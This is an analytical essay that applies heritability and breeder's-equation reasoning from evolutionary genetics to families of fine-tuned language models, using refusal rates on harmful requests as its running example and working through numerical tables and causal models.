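
The derivation also uses squared distances, whereas the study's main measure is cosine similarity. The two measures can disagree because cosine ignores a vector's length. Suppose a parent's record is (10, 0) and its two children's are (15, 3) and (5, 3). Each child is at a squared distance of 34 from the parent, and the children are at a squared distance of 100 from each other. By cosine, however, the siblings are more alike than parent and child, with a similarity of 0.94 against an average of 0.92. All six of the study's measures agreed, so it is unlikely that cosine alone produced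 the result. But none of the six measured squared distance, so the condition m² > s² does not follow directly from that result.

### Testing behaviour instead of records

The test is more informative when applied to models' behavior. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares public fine-tuned models with the instruction-tuned model each came from. It uses fifteen benchmarks to give every model four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better: refusing harmful requests (safety), refusing to help with cyberattacks (cyber), accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The paper reports each model's change on each score, so an analyst can run the test on its figures. The table gives the average squared distances for the seven children of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the four children of Qwen3-1.7B.

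| Score | Llama: parent–child | Llama: siblings | Qwen: parent–child | Qwen: siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 41 | 74 | 132 | 352 |
| Cyber | 191 | 445 | 86 | 215 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 39 | 77 | 459 | 150 |
| General ability | 94 | 32 | 126 | 108 |
| All four together | 366 | 629 | 803 | 825 |

General ability passes the test in both families. All eleven children lost some of it, about nine points on average. The Qwen children also refused harmless requests more often, by 20 points on average, but five of the seven Llama children changed by less than two points and the other two refused less often. On safety and cyber, the scatter among siblings exceeds any shared shift. In the Llama family, one child lost 29.9 points on cyber while another gained 16.2. Pooling all four scores hides the loss of general ability, because siblings are then farther apart than parent and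 child in both families. The analyst should therefore test one trait at a time, or choose the set of traits before looking at the results.

The samples are small, and Han and Takahashi deliberately picked children with different tasks and training methods, including some models meant to be unsafe. That variety increases s² and makes the test harder to pass. Even so, general ability shows a clearer shared direction than the other traits. Few developers would deliberately lower it, so the shift is probably a side effect of specialised training.

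Other studies of behaviour also find directions that depend on the fine-tuning recipe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical model violated safety rules less often in seven of the 14 pairs, and the average difference of −0.034 was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). But the UltraMedical models, fine-tuned on Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Models in one developer's series can therefore change in a shared direction that disappears in the average over all medical models.

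A change in a single child, however large, cannot show whether changes have a direction, because one change gives no estimate of s². *SafeTune* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent, while its score on medical exam questions barely changed. To learn whether other children fine-tuned on medical data would also show this 29.5-point drop, the researchers would have to fine-tune several more.

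Distances between outputs give indirect evidence from larger families. Ogawa and colleagues built fine-tuning trees to test their method of inferring parentage. On these trees, a simpler method that links the models whose predictions disagree least found the right parent 62 per cent of the time. It would have recovered the whole tree if every model were closest to its own parent and children. It was right 70 per cent of the time in trees with varied tasks, but only 50 per cent in trees of the same structure where every model trained on some form of summarisation. Similar recipes seem to pull the children towards each other, as a shared shift would, but similar tasks could instead leave smaller differences that noise hides more easily.

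*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) found that output similarity is highest between parent and child and falls with each further generation. Both directed and undirected change could produce this pattern, because a grandchild has been through two rounds of change either way. Distinguishing them requires comparing siblings, which are at the same depth of the tree.

### The same models can pass on one trait and fail on another

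Model weights behave differently from the Hugging Face records. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, fine-tuned an image classifier three times with identical settings and different random seeds. In all three cases the siblings' weights were farther from each other than from the parent's. Identical settings should produce the largest possible shared shift, yet the scatter from random seeds alone was larger in weight space. A model has millions of weights or more, and s² sums the variance of all of them.

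One summary of the same weights, their kurtosis, does change in a consistent direction, even though the weights as a whole fail the test. Kurtosis measures how many of the weights are extreme outliers. Horwitz and colleagues found that it falls almost continuously during fine-tuning on a specialised task, and they use this to work out which of two related models is the parent. Similarly, the models in a family could diverge widely in most of their behaviour and still all shift the same way on refusal.

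A positive result on metadata is therefore consistent with a negative one on weights. Neither predicts the result for refusal, so refusal has to be measured directly.

### What a shared shift can come from

A positive result shows that, on the chosen trait, the children's shared shift was larger than the spread among them, but not that anyone intended the shift. The loss of general ability in Han and Takahashi's models looks like an unintended bias, whereas a company that trains every child to refuse more intends the change. The sibling test can't distinguish these cases without knowledge of the training recipes.

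Selection before release can also create a shift. Suppose developers fine-tune twenty versions of a model, with changes in refusal rate scattered evenly around zero, and upload only the two that refuse least. Both published models will refuse less than their parent, although training did not change the refusal rate on average. The shift is real among the published models, but it would poorly predict what happens when a developer fine-tunes the same parent once and keeps the result.

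The derivation also assumes that the siblings' deviations are independent. On Hugging Face, one developer may upload several near-copies, such as checkpoints from a single training run. If the deviations of two siblings have correlation r, their expected squared distance is 2s²(1 − r), and siblings are on average closer to each other than to their parent whenever m² > s²(1 − 2r). If r is above one half, siblings pass the test without any shift. Keeping one child per developer removes most of this problem.

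Error in measuring the parent shifts every child's measured change by the same amount. If a parent's true refusal rate is 60 per cent and the analyst tests it once on 100 prompts, the standard error is almost 5 points. A measurement of 65 would make every child's change look 5 points lower than it is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, found that safety scores also vary with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The analyst should test the parent several times, with the same prompts and settings as the children, and average the results.

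A direction found in one family may not hold in others, and even a direction common to many families may have a cause other than inheritance. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 32 models from six families to 10,000 prompts. Models clustered by family, but the distances between families shrank over time. Developers at different companies may be moving their models towards similar behaviour. If so, part of the shift shared by a family's children is due to when they were released. Comparing children from different families released in the same months would show how large that part is.

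Finally, the test cannot distinguish a uniform shift, which leaves the parent–offspring slope unchanged, from tuning towards a fixed target, which lowers it. The two look identical within one family, so estimating the slope requires families whose parents differ.

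## Estimating parent–child resemblance when developers aim at a target

Estimating a parent–offspring slope requires parents whose traits differ, each with at least one child. For refusal rates, the slope is the covariance of the parents' and children's rates divided by the variance of the parents' rates. A maize breeder can treat the slope as a heritability because nobody adjusts a seedling's oil content towards a target. Developers do adjust child models, often towards a target refusal rate, so the slope depends on how they decide what to change.

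### Three rules for changing a trait

Let x be the parent's refusal rate in per cent, and let e be the scatter between training runs, which averages zero and is unrelated to x. Under the simplest rule, every developer adds the same number of points m:

child = x + m + e

The push m is the same for every family, so it moves the whole line up without tilting it, and the slope is 1.

Under the second rule, developers have a target T and close a fraction k of the gap between the parent and the target:

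child = x + k(T − x) + e = (1 − k)x + kT + e

The term kT is constant, so the slope of the regression of children on parents is 1 − k. If the target T is 90 per cent and k is 0.8, a parent that refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests has children that refuse 84 per cent on average, because training closes 24 points of the 30-point gap between the parent and the target.

Targets can also vary with the parent. A company with a strict model may want a strict successor, while a company with a lax one accepts a laxer successor. Write the target as T = a + βx + u, where β is the slope of the target on the parent's rate and u is the part of the target that has nothing to do with the parent. Substituting this into the second rule gives

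child = (1 − k + kβ)x + ka + ku + e

and a slope of 1 − k + kβ. The table applies the three rules to the same three parents, leaving out the scatter. The push is 10 points, k is 0.8, and in the last column the target rises by half a point for each point of the parent's rate (β = 0.5), passing through 90 for a parent at 70.

| Parent's refusal rate | Constant push | Correction towards 90 | Target rises with parent |
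|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| 70 | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| 80 | 90 | 88 | 92 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If every developer wants a child ten points stricter than its parent, β is 1 and the slope is 1 for any k. A negative β means that developers overcompensate, for instance by aiming unusually low because the parent was known for refusing too much. When k is 0.8, a β of −0.25 makes the slope zero.

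When k is 1, training erases the parent's own refusal rate and the slope equals β. Parents and children then resemble each other only because developers keep similar targets. Something similar may happen between generations of large companies' models, since Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 from scratch, yet its refusal pattern resembled Llama 2's. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that the variance of needless refusals across generations of Qwen models was only 0.12. The evidence is thin, because the paper compares only a few generations per family and the difference between the Llama and Qwen families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

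### What a low slope measures

The slope in the second column of results above is only 0.2 because developers strongly correct refusal rates toward their target. Refusal is inherited perfectly, since an unmodified copy of any parent refuses exactly as often as the parent does. A geneticist would wrongly conclude from this slope that refusal is weakly inherited.

Weak transmission through the weights can produce the same number. Let c be the share of a parent's deviation from the average that survives fine-tuning that doesn't target refusal. If targets are unrelated to parents, the slope becomes (1 − k)c. Perfect transmission with strong correction (c = 1, k = 0.8) gives 0.2, and so does poor transmission with no correction (c = 0.2, k = 0). The difference matters to a developer who plans to fine-tune a strict model for an unrelated task, such as translation. In the first case the child will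 stay strict, and in the second it will lose most of its parent's deviation from the average.

An analyst can distinguish the two cases by looking only at children whose recipes had nothing to do with refusal, where k is close to zero and the slope estimates c. If the developers' targets are on record, the analyst can instead regress the child's rate on both the parent's rate and the target. The coefficient on the target then estimates k, and the coefficient on the parent's rate estimates (1 − k)c. For example, coefficients of 0.8 on the target and 0.2 on the parent's rate imply that c is 1.

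Few developers publish a numerical target, and their aims can differ widely. The fine-tuned models in Han and Takahashi's study include guardrail models, trained to catch harmful content, and models whose developers deliberately removed refusal. Such differences do not bias the slope if they are unrelated to the parent, but they can make it hard to estimate. Suppose that half of all developers aim at 95 per cent and half at 5, with k at 0.8. The difference in targets alone scatters the children around the line with a standard deviation of 36 points. If the parents' rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the analyst needs more than 5,000 independent parent–child pairs to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1. Han and Takahashi's sample is far too small for this.

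Errors in measuring the parents also lower the estimated slope. If the parents' true rates lie around 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the analyst tests each parent on 100 prompts, the error nearly doubles the variance of the measured rates, and the estimated slope falls to 54 per cent of its true value. With 1,000 prompts, the estimate is 92 per cent of the true value.

### The breeder's equation under a target

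The breeder's equation, R = h²S, multiplies the slope by the selection differential. Suppose a population of models refuses 70 per cent of harmful requests on average. Developers choose parents with an average of 75, then correct the children towards a target of 90 with k at 0.8. The slope is 0.2 and S is 5, so the equation predicts a rise of 1 point. But the children average 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 90 = 87 per cent, a rise of 17 points.

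If the target is 20 instead, perhaps because developers want models that seldom refuse, the slope and S stay the same, so the equation again predicts a rise of 1 point. But the children average 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 20 = 31 per cent, a fall of 39 points.

The equation leaves out the transmission bias, k(T − 70), which is +16 points for the first target and −40 for the second. It still gives the correct effect of selection. Children of average parents would have averaged 86 per cent with the first target and 30 per cent with the second, so selecting parents more strictly added exactly 1 point in each case. An analyst can use the equation as it stands to estimate how much stricter selection helps under a fixed policy. Forecasting the children's average also requires the intercept of the fitted line, which is 72 for the first target. The full line, 72 + 0.2x, gives the correct 87 per cent for parents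 at 75 per cent.

### Publishing the best of several runs

Selection before release can shift the scores of published children even when training does not. If developers always publish the strictest of several runs, and make the same number of runs for every parent, selection raises the children's scores by a constant amount on average and does not change the slope. With five runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the increase is 5.8 points, because the largest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

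Publishing the version closest to a target has a different effect. Suppose that training does not aim at the target (k = 0) and that developers publish whichever of five runs comes nearest to 90 per cent. Published children then average 90 for a parent at 90, about 86 for a parent at 80, and about 76 for a parent at 70. The slope is therefore close to 1 between the two laxer parents but only about 0.4 between the two stricter ones. A straight line through all three points has a slope of about 0.7, which would look to an analyst like partial correction during training, even though training made no such correction.

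To measure this distortion, researchers need the runs that developers discarded. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports on five similarly fine-tuned models that varied in harmfulness. If a developer had released only the safest one, outsiders would have mistaken its level of harmfulness for the recipe's normal result.

Merged models raise the same difficulty. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found that merged models generally perform between their parents, which supports using the parental average as a predictor. *Model Merging* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that creates many merges and looks for the most accurate. To reduce testing, the search assumes that a merged model's abilities are a linear combination of its parents' abilities. According to the paper, merging can damage performance in ways that break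 this assumption, but the assumption is still justified because only merges that improve performance are of interest. This is reasonable for a search, but merges selected this way can't show how merged models in general resemble their parents.

### The causal model behind the breeder's equation

The breeder's equation can look like plain arithmetic, but it depends on how reproduction works. The philosopher of biology Jun Otsuka derived it from an explicit causal model, first in *Causal Foundations of Evolutionary Genetics* (2014). The version in Otsuka's *A critical review of the statisticalist debate* (2015) answers philosophers who hold that evolutionary theory describes statistical patterns and makes no claims about causes. It covers organisms with one parent, as most AI models have, and makes four assumptions:

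- A parent's genes affect its trait, and the trait affects how many offspring it has.
- The genes pass to the offspring unchanged and affect the offspring's trait in the same way.
- The environmental influences on the parent's trait, on its number of offspring and on the offspring's trait are all independent.
- Every effect is linear.

Let Xᵢ be the number of copies of gene *i*, with effect αᵢ on the trait. Z is the parent's trait, W its number of offspring and γ the effect of the trait on that number. The E terms stand for environmental influences, and a prime marks the offspring:

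Z = Σ αᵢXᵢ + E_Z

W = γZ + E_W

X′ᵢ = Xᵢ

Z′ = Σ αᵢX′ᵢ + E_Z′

The equation follows in three steps. First, the selection differential S is the covariance of the trait with the number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring W̄. Because E_W is independent of everything else, S = γV_P/W̄. Second, parent and offspring share only their genes, so the covariance of their traits is V_G and the slope is h² = V_G/V_P. Third, multiplying S by h² gives γV_G/W̄, which is the change in the population mean under the model if the average environmental influence stays the same from one generation to the next.

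Fine-tuning breaks the second assumption because it makes the child's weights differ from the parent's. If developers also use the parent's behaviour to decide how to train the child, they add a causal path from the parent's trait to the child's weights. Otsuka (2018), in *Ontology, Causality, and Methodology of Evolutionary Research Programs*, treats epigenetic inheritance similarly, as an extra path between parent and offspring, and shows that this path changes the equation.

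Aiming at a target can make the parent–child slope negative. Suppose half the variance in parents' measured refusal rates comes from their weights and half from their system prompts, so h² is 0.5. If a developer measures a parent's rate Z and trains the child to shift by k(T − Z) points, where T is the target rate, the slope is h² − k, which is −0.3 when k is 0.8. Parents with higher measured refusal rates then tend to have children with lower ones, because the developer also corrected for the effect of a prompt that the child did not inherit.

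The independence assumption fails in at least two ways. A company that ships parent and child with the same default system prompt gives them a shared environment, which raises the slope. The reason a parent has many children can also affect what those children are like. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, imagine a gene that raises fertility and also leads its carriers to move to a place with high radiation, where their offspring mutate more. A licence that allows any use could similarly both increase the number of a model's children and change their traits. Suppose that two parents both refuse 70 per cent of harmful requests. The one with the permissive licence attracts nine developers who each lower refusal by 10 percentage points, and the other attracts one developer who does not change it. The ten children average 61 per cent, a fall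 of 9 points. But the parents had identical refusal rates, so S is zero and the breeder's equation predicts no change.

Okasha and Otsuka set such hidden common causes aside for simplicity, and Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises them for it. The objection is especially important for model families, because a company's policy can influence which parents it uses, how it trains their children and which prompts it ships. Linearity is also doubtful at the extremes, since no model can refuse more than 100 per cent of requests.

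Okasha and Otsuka show that, under the standard assumptions, a hypothetical intervention could change the selection differential, the heritability or the transmission bias without changing the other two. When developers correct models towards a target, changing k changes both the heritability and the transmission bias. In the example with a target of 90, raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the slope from 0.2 to 0.1 and increases the transmission bias from 16 to 18 points. Changing the bias alone requires changing the target.

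### Predicting benchmark scores from ancestry

An analyst can still predict a child's trait from its ancestry. This requires only a stable relation between parents and children, which can come from inherited weights, developers' habits or both. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested how well family links predict benchmark scores. They used up to 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, and 21,065 questions from six benchmarks. They took the family links from the models' tags and from the configuration files of merged models.

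Tamura and colleagues compared three methods. The first predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly by averaging the results of its recorded relatives on the same question. The second is matrix factorisation, a technique common in recommendation systems. It gives each model and each question a list of numbers and adjusts the lists so that combining them reproduces the known results. Tamura and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the lists of related models close together, so that a model with few or no test results gets a list similar to those of its relatives. They added a similar penalty for questions with similar wording. The third method, the baseline, is a neural network that uses each model's architecture, size and type (fine-tuned, merged or other) but no family links.

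The first experiment used only models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, with 105 for training, 20 for tuning the methods and 18 for testing. The second used models of many kinds, with 2,534 for training and 200 for testing. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual performance.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B family | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation with family links | 0.719 | 0.579 |
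| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural network without family links | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Within the Qwen family, averaging relatives' scores did badly on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, with a correlation of 0.175 against 0.702 for the matrix factorisation. It did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.433), and on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories (0.612). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a great deal but leave specialised knowledge and complex reasoning closer to the parent's level. Under the target rule, this may be because developers often train for instruction-following on purpose, so k is high and the parent's score carries little information about the child's.

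The evidence for single skills is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The baseline also scored 0.612 on MuSR, although the only input that could help it distinguish among Qwen descendants was whether a model was fine-tuned or merged. With 18 models in the test set, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.612 runs from 0.20 to 0.84.

It is also unclear how much the family penalty contributes to the best method. When Tamura and colleagues varied its strength from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, the accuracy of predictions for individual questions stayed between 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. They take this as a sign that family information is robust. But a penalty of 10⁻⁹ is almost no penalty, so the result could also mean that most of the accuracy comes from the rest of the method. The average of relatives gives clearer evidence that family information helps, because it uses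 only family links, and across all models it had twice the baseline's correlation.

A simpler forecast did even better on a different benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) took 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had a TruthfulQA score. They predicted each score by averaging the scores of the nearest models in the family tree. With five neighbours, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.885, and the average error was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. The 300 scored models may not be typical, since fewer than 15 per cent of models on Hugging Face report any accuracy figure.

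### When developers change their habits

Ancestry predicts well in these studies partly because relatives share weights, and perhaps also because they share developers, datasets and training trends. Even a change that shifts all children in the same direction, as Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face, doesn't make a forecast less accurate if the forecast already accounts for it. Okasha and Otsuka point out that any such forecast assumes the causal structure stays the same, which past observations alone cannot justify. Tamura and colleagues drew their training and test models from the same leaderboard, so similar development habits probably shaped both groups.

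Suppose an analyst fits the line 72 + 0.2x while developers aim at 90 per cent, and the developers then switch to a target of 20. For parents at 75, the line still predicts that children will average 87 per cent, but the actual average is 31. The slope has not changed, so the line ranks the children as well as before and the correlation between predictions and results stays the same, even though the forecasts are 56 points too high on average. Tamura and colleagues chose correlation because they wanted to rank models, which is sensible for someone choosing the most promising merge. But a regulator or customer cannot use a correlation to judge whether a new model will meet a fixed threshold for refusal.

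A rise in k also makes the parents' ranking a less reliable guide to their children's. If the parents' rates and the scatter between runs both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between parent and child is 0.71 when developers push every model by the same amount. It drops to 0.20 when they start correcting towards a common target with k at 0.8.

Developers sometimes change the target between generations, as OpenAI did when it replaced refusal training with safe completions between o3 and GPT-5. A family can also pass to a new developer. DeepSeek made the 7B model in its R1 series by training a Qwen model on R1's outputs. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that this model gave unsafe answers to 29.71 per cent of the toxic prompts in the benchmark OR-Bench, compared with 0.16 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B, a close relative. The paper finds that one model is a reasonable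 guide to the safety behaviour of its family, but cautions that this may not hold for future generations, because it depends on whether companies keep the same training objectives.

Forecasts can use the recipe as well as the parent. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses data quality and easily computed signals from early training, such as changes in the loss, to predict how much a dataset will improve a model. This kind of method can make forecasts for a new recipe before any of its children appear on a leaderboard, but it requires access to the data and the first training steps, which outsiders rarely have.

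An analyst who has only ancestry data can still test whether developers' habits have changed by fitting the parent–child line to children released before a certain date and applying it to later ones. If the later children lie above or below the line by a similar amount, the developers' targets have probably moved. If the slope has changed, developers may be correcting more or less strongly than before, or choosing their targets differently for strict and lax parents.

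## Reading a variance share when developers chose the treatments

A change in developers' habits can also change heritability, even if the base models stay the same. H² is a share of the total variance, which depends on how varied the environments were. In a model family, developers set that variation when they choose recipes.

Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, use an example with two plant genotypes at three temperatures. Suppose instead that developers fine-tune two base models, A and B, with three recipes each. Let the base model's identity be the genotype and the recipe the environment, and treat the plants' heights as refusal rates in per cent:

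| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Base model B | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

All six combinations are equally common. The averages for A and B are each 5 points from the overall mean of 15, so V_G is 25. The recipe averages are 5, 0 and 5 points from that mean, so V_E is 50/3, or 16.7. The total variance V_P is 41.7, and H² is 25/41.7, or 0.60.

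The developers might instead all use recipe 2, or use recipes whose effects are twice as far apart, so that the refusal rates are 0, 10 and 20 per cent for A and 10, 20 and 30 per cent for B. The table also includes a population where most developers use recipe 2 and one where most start from A.

| Developers' choices | V_G | V_E | H² | B's rate minus A's under the same recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
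| Three recipes, equally common | 25 | 16.7 | 0.60 | 10 points |
| Recipe 2 only | 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 points |
| Recipe effects twice as far apart | 25 | 66.7 | 0.27 | 10 points |
| 80 per cent recipe 2, 10 per cent each of the others | 25 | 5 | 0.83 | 10 points |
| Three recipes, but 90 per cent of models start from A | 9 | 16.7 | 0.35 | 10 points |

H² ranges from 0.27 to 1, while the effect of the base model is 10 points throughout. Recipes can affect refusal even when H² is 1. In the population that uses only recipe 2, a developer who switched to recipe 3 would raise refusal by 5 points.

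### What happens if everyone uses one base model

Lu and Bourrat give the 0.60 in the first table an exact causal meaning. They use structural causal models, a framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which describes each variable by an equation for how its causes determine it. With G = 1 for A, G = 2 for B, and E = 1, 2 or 3 for the recipe, the equation for the refusal rate P is

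P = −10 + 10G + 5E

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Setting G to 1 means developers make every model from A without changing the recipes. The refusal rates are then 5, 10 and 15, and their variance is 16.7 instead of 41.7, a fall of 60 per cent. Setting G to 2 gives rates of 15, 20 and 25, with the same fall in variance. H² is therefore the share of the variance that disappears when every individual has the same genotype, whichever genotype that is. Giving every model the same recipe would remove the other 40 per cent.

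This prediction is about spread, and a regulator may care more about the average. The models would refuse 10 per cent of harmful requests on average if every developer used A and 20 per cent if every developer used B, but H² is the same for both policies.

Interpreting a variance share causally requires that the effects of base model and recipe be additive and that developers choose recipes independently of the base model. Either condition can easily fail in a model family.

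### When a recipe affects base models differently

Lu and Bourrat's second example keeps A's results and changes B's, so that recipe 3 is the strictest for A and the most lenient for B:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Base model B | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| Average | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

The total variance is 49.7. The base model accounts for 25, the recipe for 0.7, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 24. H² is therefore 0.503, but no single intervention cuts the variance by 50.3 per cent. The variance falls by 66.4 per cent, to 16.7, if developers make every model from A, and by 34.2 per cent, to 32.7, if they make every model from B.

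The 50.3 per cent figure is the average of these two falls, and would be the expected fall if someone chose between A and B by tossing a coin. Lu and Bourrat doubt that the average is useful, because it merges the results of two different interventions and could mislead people about both. An industry that standardised on one base model would choose it for a reason, and would need to know the fall for that model.

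The recipe's share is even more misleading. It is only 1.3 per cent of the total variance, yet standardising recipes could change that variance greatly. If every developer used recipe 3, the models would refuse 15 and 13 per cent of harmful requests, and the variance would fall by 98 per cent. If every developer used recipe 1, the rates would be 5 and 27 per cent, and the variance would more than double, to 121. The recipe's share is small only because its effects on A and B are in opposite directions and cancel when averaged.

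Real recipes may well interact with base models, as self-distillation did with the Qwen and R1 models.

### Hogben's question to Fisher

In February 1933, the biologist Lancelot Hogben asked Ronald Fisher, who had invented the analysis of variance, what it meant to attribute 90 per cent of the variance to heredity. Did it mean that the variance would fall by only 10 per cent in a uniform environment, or that it would fall by 90 per cent without genetic differences? Fisher replied that the two statements were equivalent if every genotype had an equal chance of experiencing each environment.

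Hogben answered with data on fruit flies that a researcher named Krafka had published in 1920. Krafka had raised strains with unusually small eyes at different temperatures and counted the facets in their eyes:

| Strain | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bar | 189 | 74 |
| Ultra-bar | 52 | 25 |

In a population with equal numbers in each of the four groups, genotype and temperature are independent, as Fisher required. The strain accounts for 55 per cent of the variance, which is about 3,906. Yet the variance would be 15 per cent lower (3,306) if all the flies were low-bar and 95 per cent lower (182) if all were ultra-bar. Hogben also pointed out that a uniform environment could increase the variance. Raising all the flies at 25 °C would reduce it to 600, but raising them all at 15 °C would increase it to 4,692.

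Fisher now agreed that the analysis of variance handles only additive effects, and added that nobody is obliged to divide a variance that is hard to separate into parts. But he thought such cases were exceptional and that a better scale of measurement would remove many of them. For the flies, he suggested logarithms. With the logarithms of Krafka's numbers, the strain's share of the variance is 67 per cent, and the variance falls by 58 per cent if all the flies are low-bar and by 75 per cent if all are ultra-bar. The gap between the two interventions is much smaller than with the raw numbers, but it remains.

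A change of scale can't make the effects add in the second table of refusal rates. B refuses more than A under recipe 1 and less under recipe 3, and any scale that keeps the rates in order also keeps that reversal. Even when another scale does make the effects add, a company that wants to know how many requests its model will refuse needs an answer in percentages.

Fisher and Hogben also disagreed about how common interactions are. In 1923 Fisher tested twelve potato varieties under several fertiliser treatments and found no sign that the varieties responded differently. In a 1935 letter he called the importance of such interactions "possible, but unproved". Hogben saw them as a normal result of development and cited physiological experiments in which they appeared. Both had little evidence at the time, and we cannot assume either view holds for language models without testing it.

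Fisher estimated in 1918 that non-heritable causes probably accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variance in human measurements such as height. Hogben (1933), in *Nature and nurture*, objected that people used such figures to argue that a fairer distribution of medical care would achieve little. An analyst would make the same mistake by concluding from the recipe's 1.3 per cent share that better safety training can't change refusal.

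### When developers match the recipe to the base model

Lu and Bourrat's third example uses the additive refusal rates again but makes some combinations more common than others. Of 100 models, 45 come from A, with 10, 15 and 20 using recipes 1, 2 and 3, and 55 come from B, with 15, 20 and 20 using them. B still refuses 10 points more than A under any given recipe, but A gets the stricter recipes slightly more often, so their averages differ by only 9.3 points. The total variance is 37.2 and H² is 0.581.

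The effect of moving every developer to one base model depends on why recipes and base models go together. If developers choose the recipe to suit the base model, then after a switch to A they would all choose recipes in the proportions that A's developers use now, and the variance would fall by 58.6 per cent. After a switch to B, it would fall by 57.8 per cent. If developers instead choose the recipe first and then look for a base model that suits it, or if a company policy determines both, the recipes would stay as they are after the switch.

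To predict the result in the second and third cases, an analyst compares the base models within each recipe, then weights the recipes by how common they are in the whole population. This procedure, called back-door adjustment, removes the part of the difference between A and B that comes from their different recipes. It gives a fall of 57.8 per cent for either base model.

All these figures are close to H² because the matching is weak. With strong matching they can differ greatly. Suppose developers compensate for the base model, giving A mostly strict recipes and B mostly lax ones. Of ten models made from A, two use recipe 2 and eight use recipe 3. Of ten made from B, eight use recipe 1 and two use recipe 2. Sixteen of the twenty models refuse 15 per cent of harmful requests, two refuse 10 per cent and two refuse 20 per cent. The total variance is 5 and the variance between the base models'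 averages is 1, so H² is 0.2.

If everyone switched to A and developers kept compensating, all the models would use recipes 2 and 3 in the proportions above, and the variance would fall by 20 per cent, to 4. If instead each recipe belonged to a development team that kept it whatever the base model, the twenty models from A would use recipe 1 eight times, recipe 2 four times and recipe 3 eight times, and the variance would rise to 20, four times its present value. The same twenty refusal rates are consistent with both outcomes. This ambiguity also affects Lynch and Bourrat's rule on covariance.

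Strong matching also leaves gaps in the data. Nobody in this population used recipe 1 on A or recipe 3 on B. The prediction of a fourfold rise uses A's rate under recipe 1 from the first table. An analyst with only the twenty models would have to assume that the effects add to estimate that rate. Developers could fill the gaps by assigning recipes to base models at random.

Interaction and covariance can also occur together. With the uneven numbers from the third example and the refusal rates from the second, H² is about 0.41. Making every model from A would cut the variance by 61 or 62 per cent, depending on why the recipes and base models are associated. Making every model from B would cut it by about 25 per cent.

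### Actual and potential difference makers

Someone starts a fire in a room by striking a match. The fire needed both the match and oxygen, but most people would say the match caused it. Lu and Bourrat, who take the example from Pearl, explain this with the probabilities of the two factors. Striking a match raises the probability of a fire by the probability that oxygen is present, which is almost 1. Adding oxygen raises it by the probability that someone strikes a match, which is small, so each factor's importance depends on how common the other is.

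The example raises a general question that goes back to John Stuart Mill. If many factors are necessary for an effect, what besides human interest could justify treating some as causes and others as background? In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) addresses this by distinguishing potential from actual difference makers. A factor is a potential difference maker if some intervention on it would change the effect. It is an actual difference maker in a population if it also varies there and its variation causes some of the differences in the effect. In classical experiments on the eye colour of fruit flies, many genes and proteins could have changed the colour, but only one gene varied among the flies, and that gene explained the differences between them.

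When all developers use recipe 2, the base model is the only actual difference maker and the recipe is only a potential one, so H² is 1. If a company makes all its models from base model A with three recipes, the recipe is the only actual difference maker and H² is 0. Each figure is correct for the differences within its own population, but changing either the base model or the recipe would change refusal in both populations.

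Waters argues that the distinction is a fact about the population and does not depend on anyone's interests. In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Northcott (2009) accepts that once someone has picked a population, the facts settle which factors are its actual difference makers. But picking the population both specifies the effect to explain and restricts the values each cause can take, so it partly determines which causes qualify. In the fly experiments, a fly that lacked a certain protein might also have had different eyes, but the population contained no such fly.

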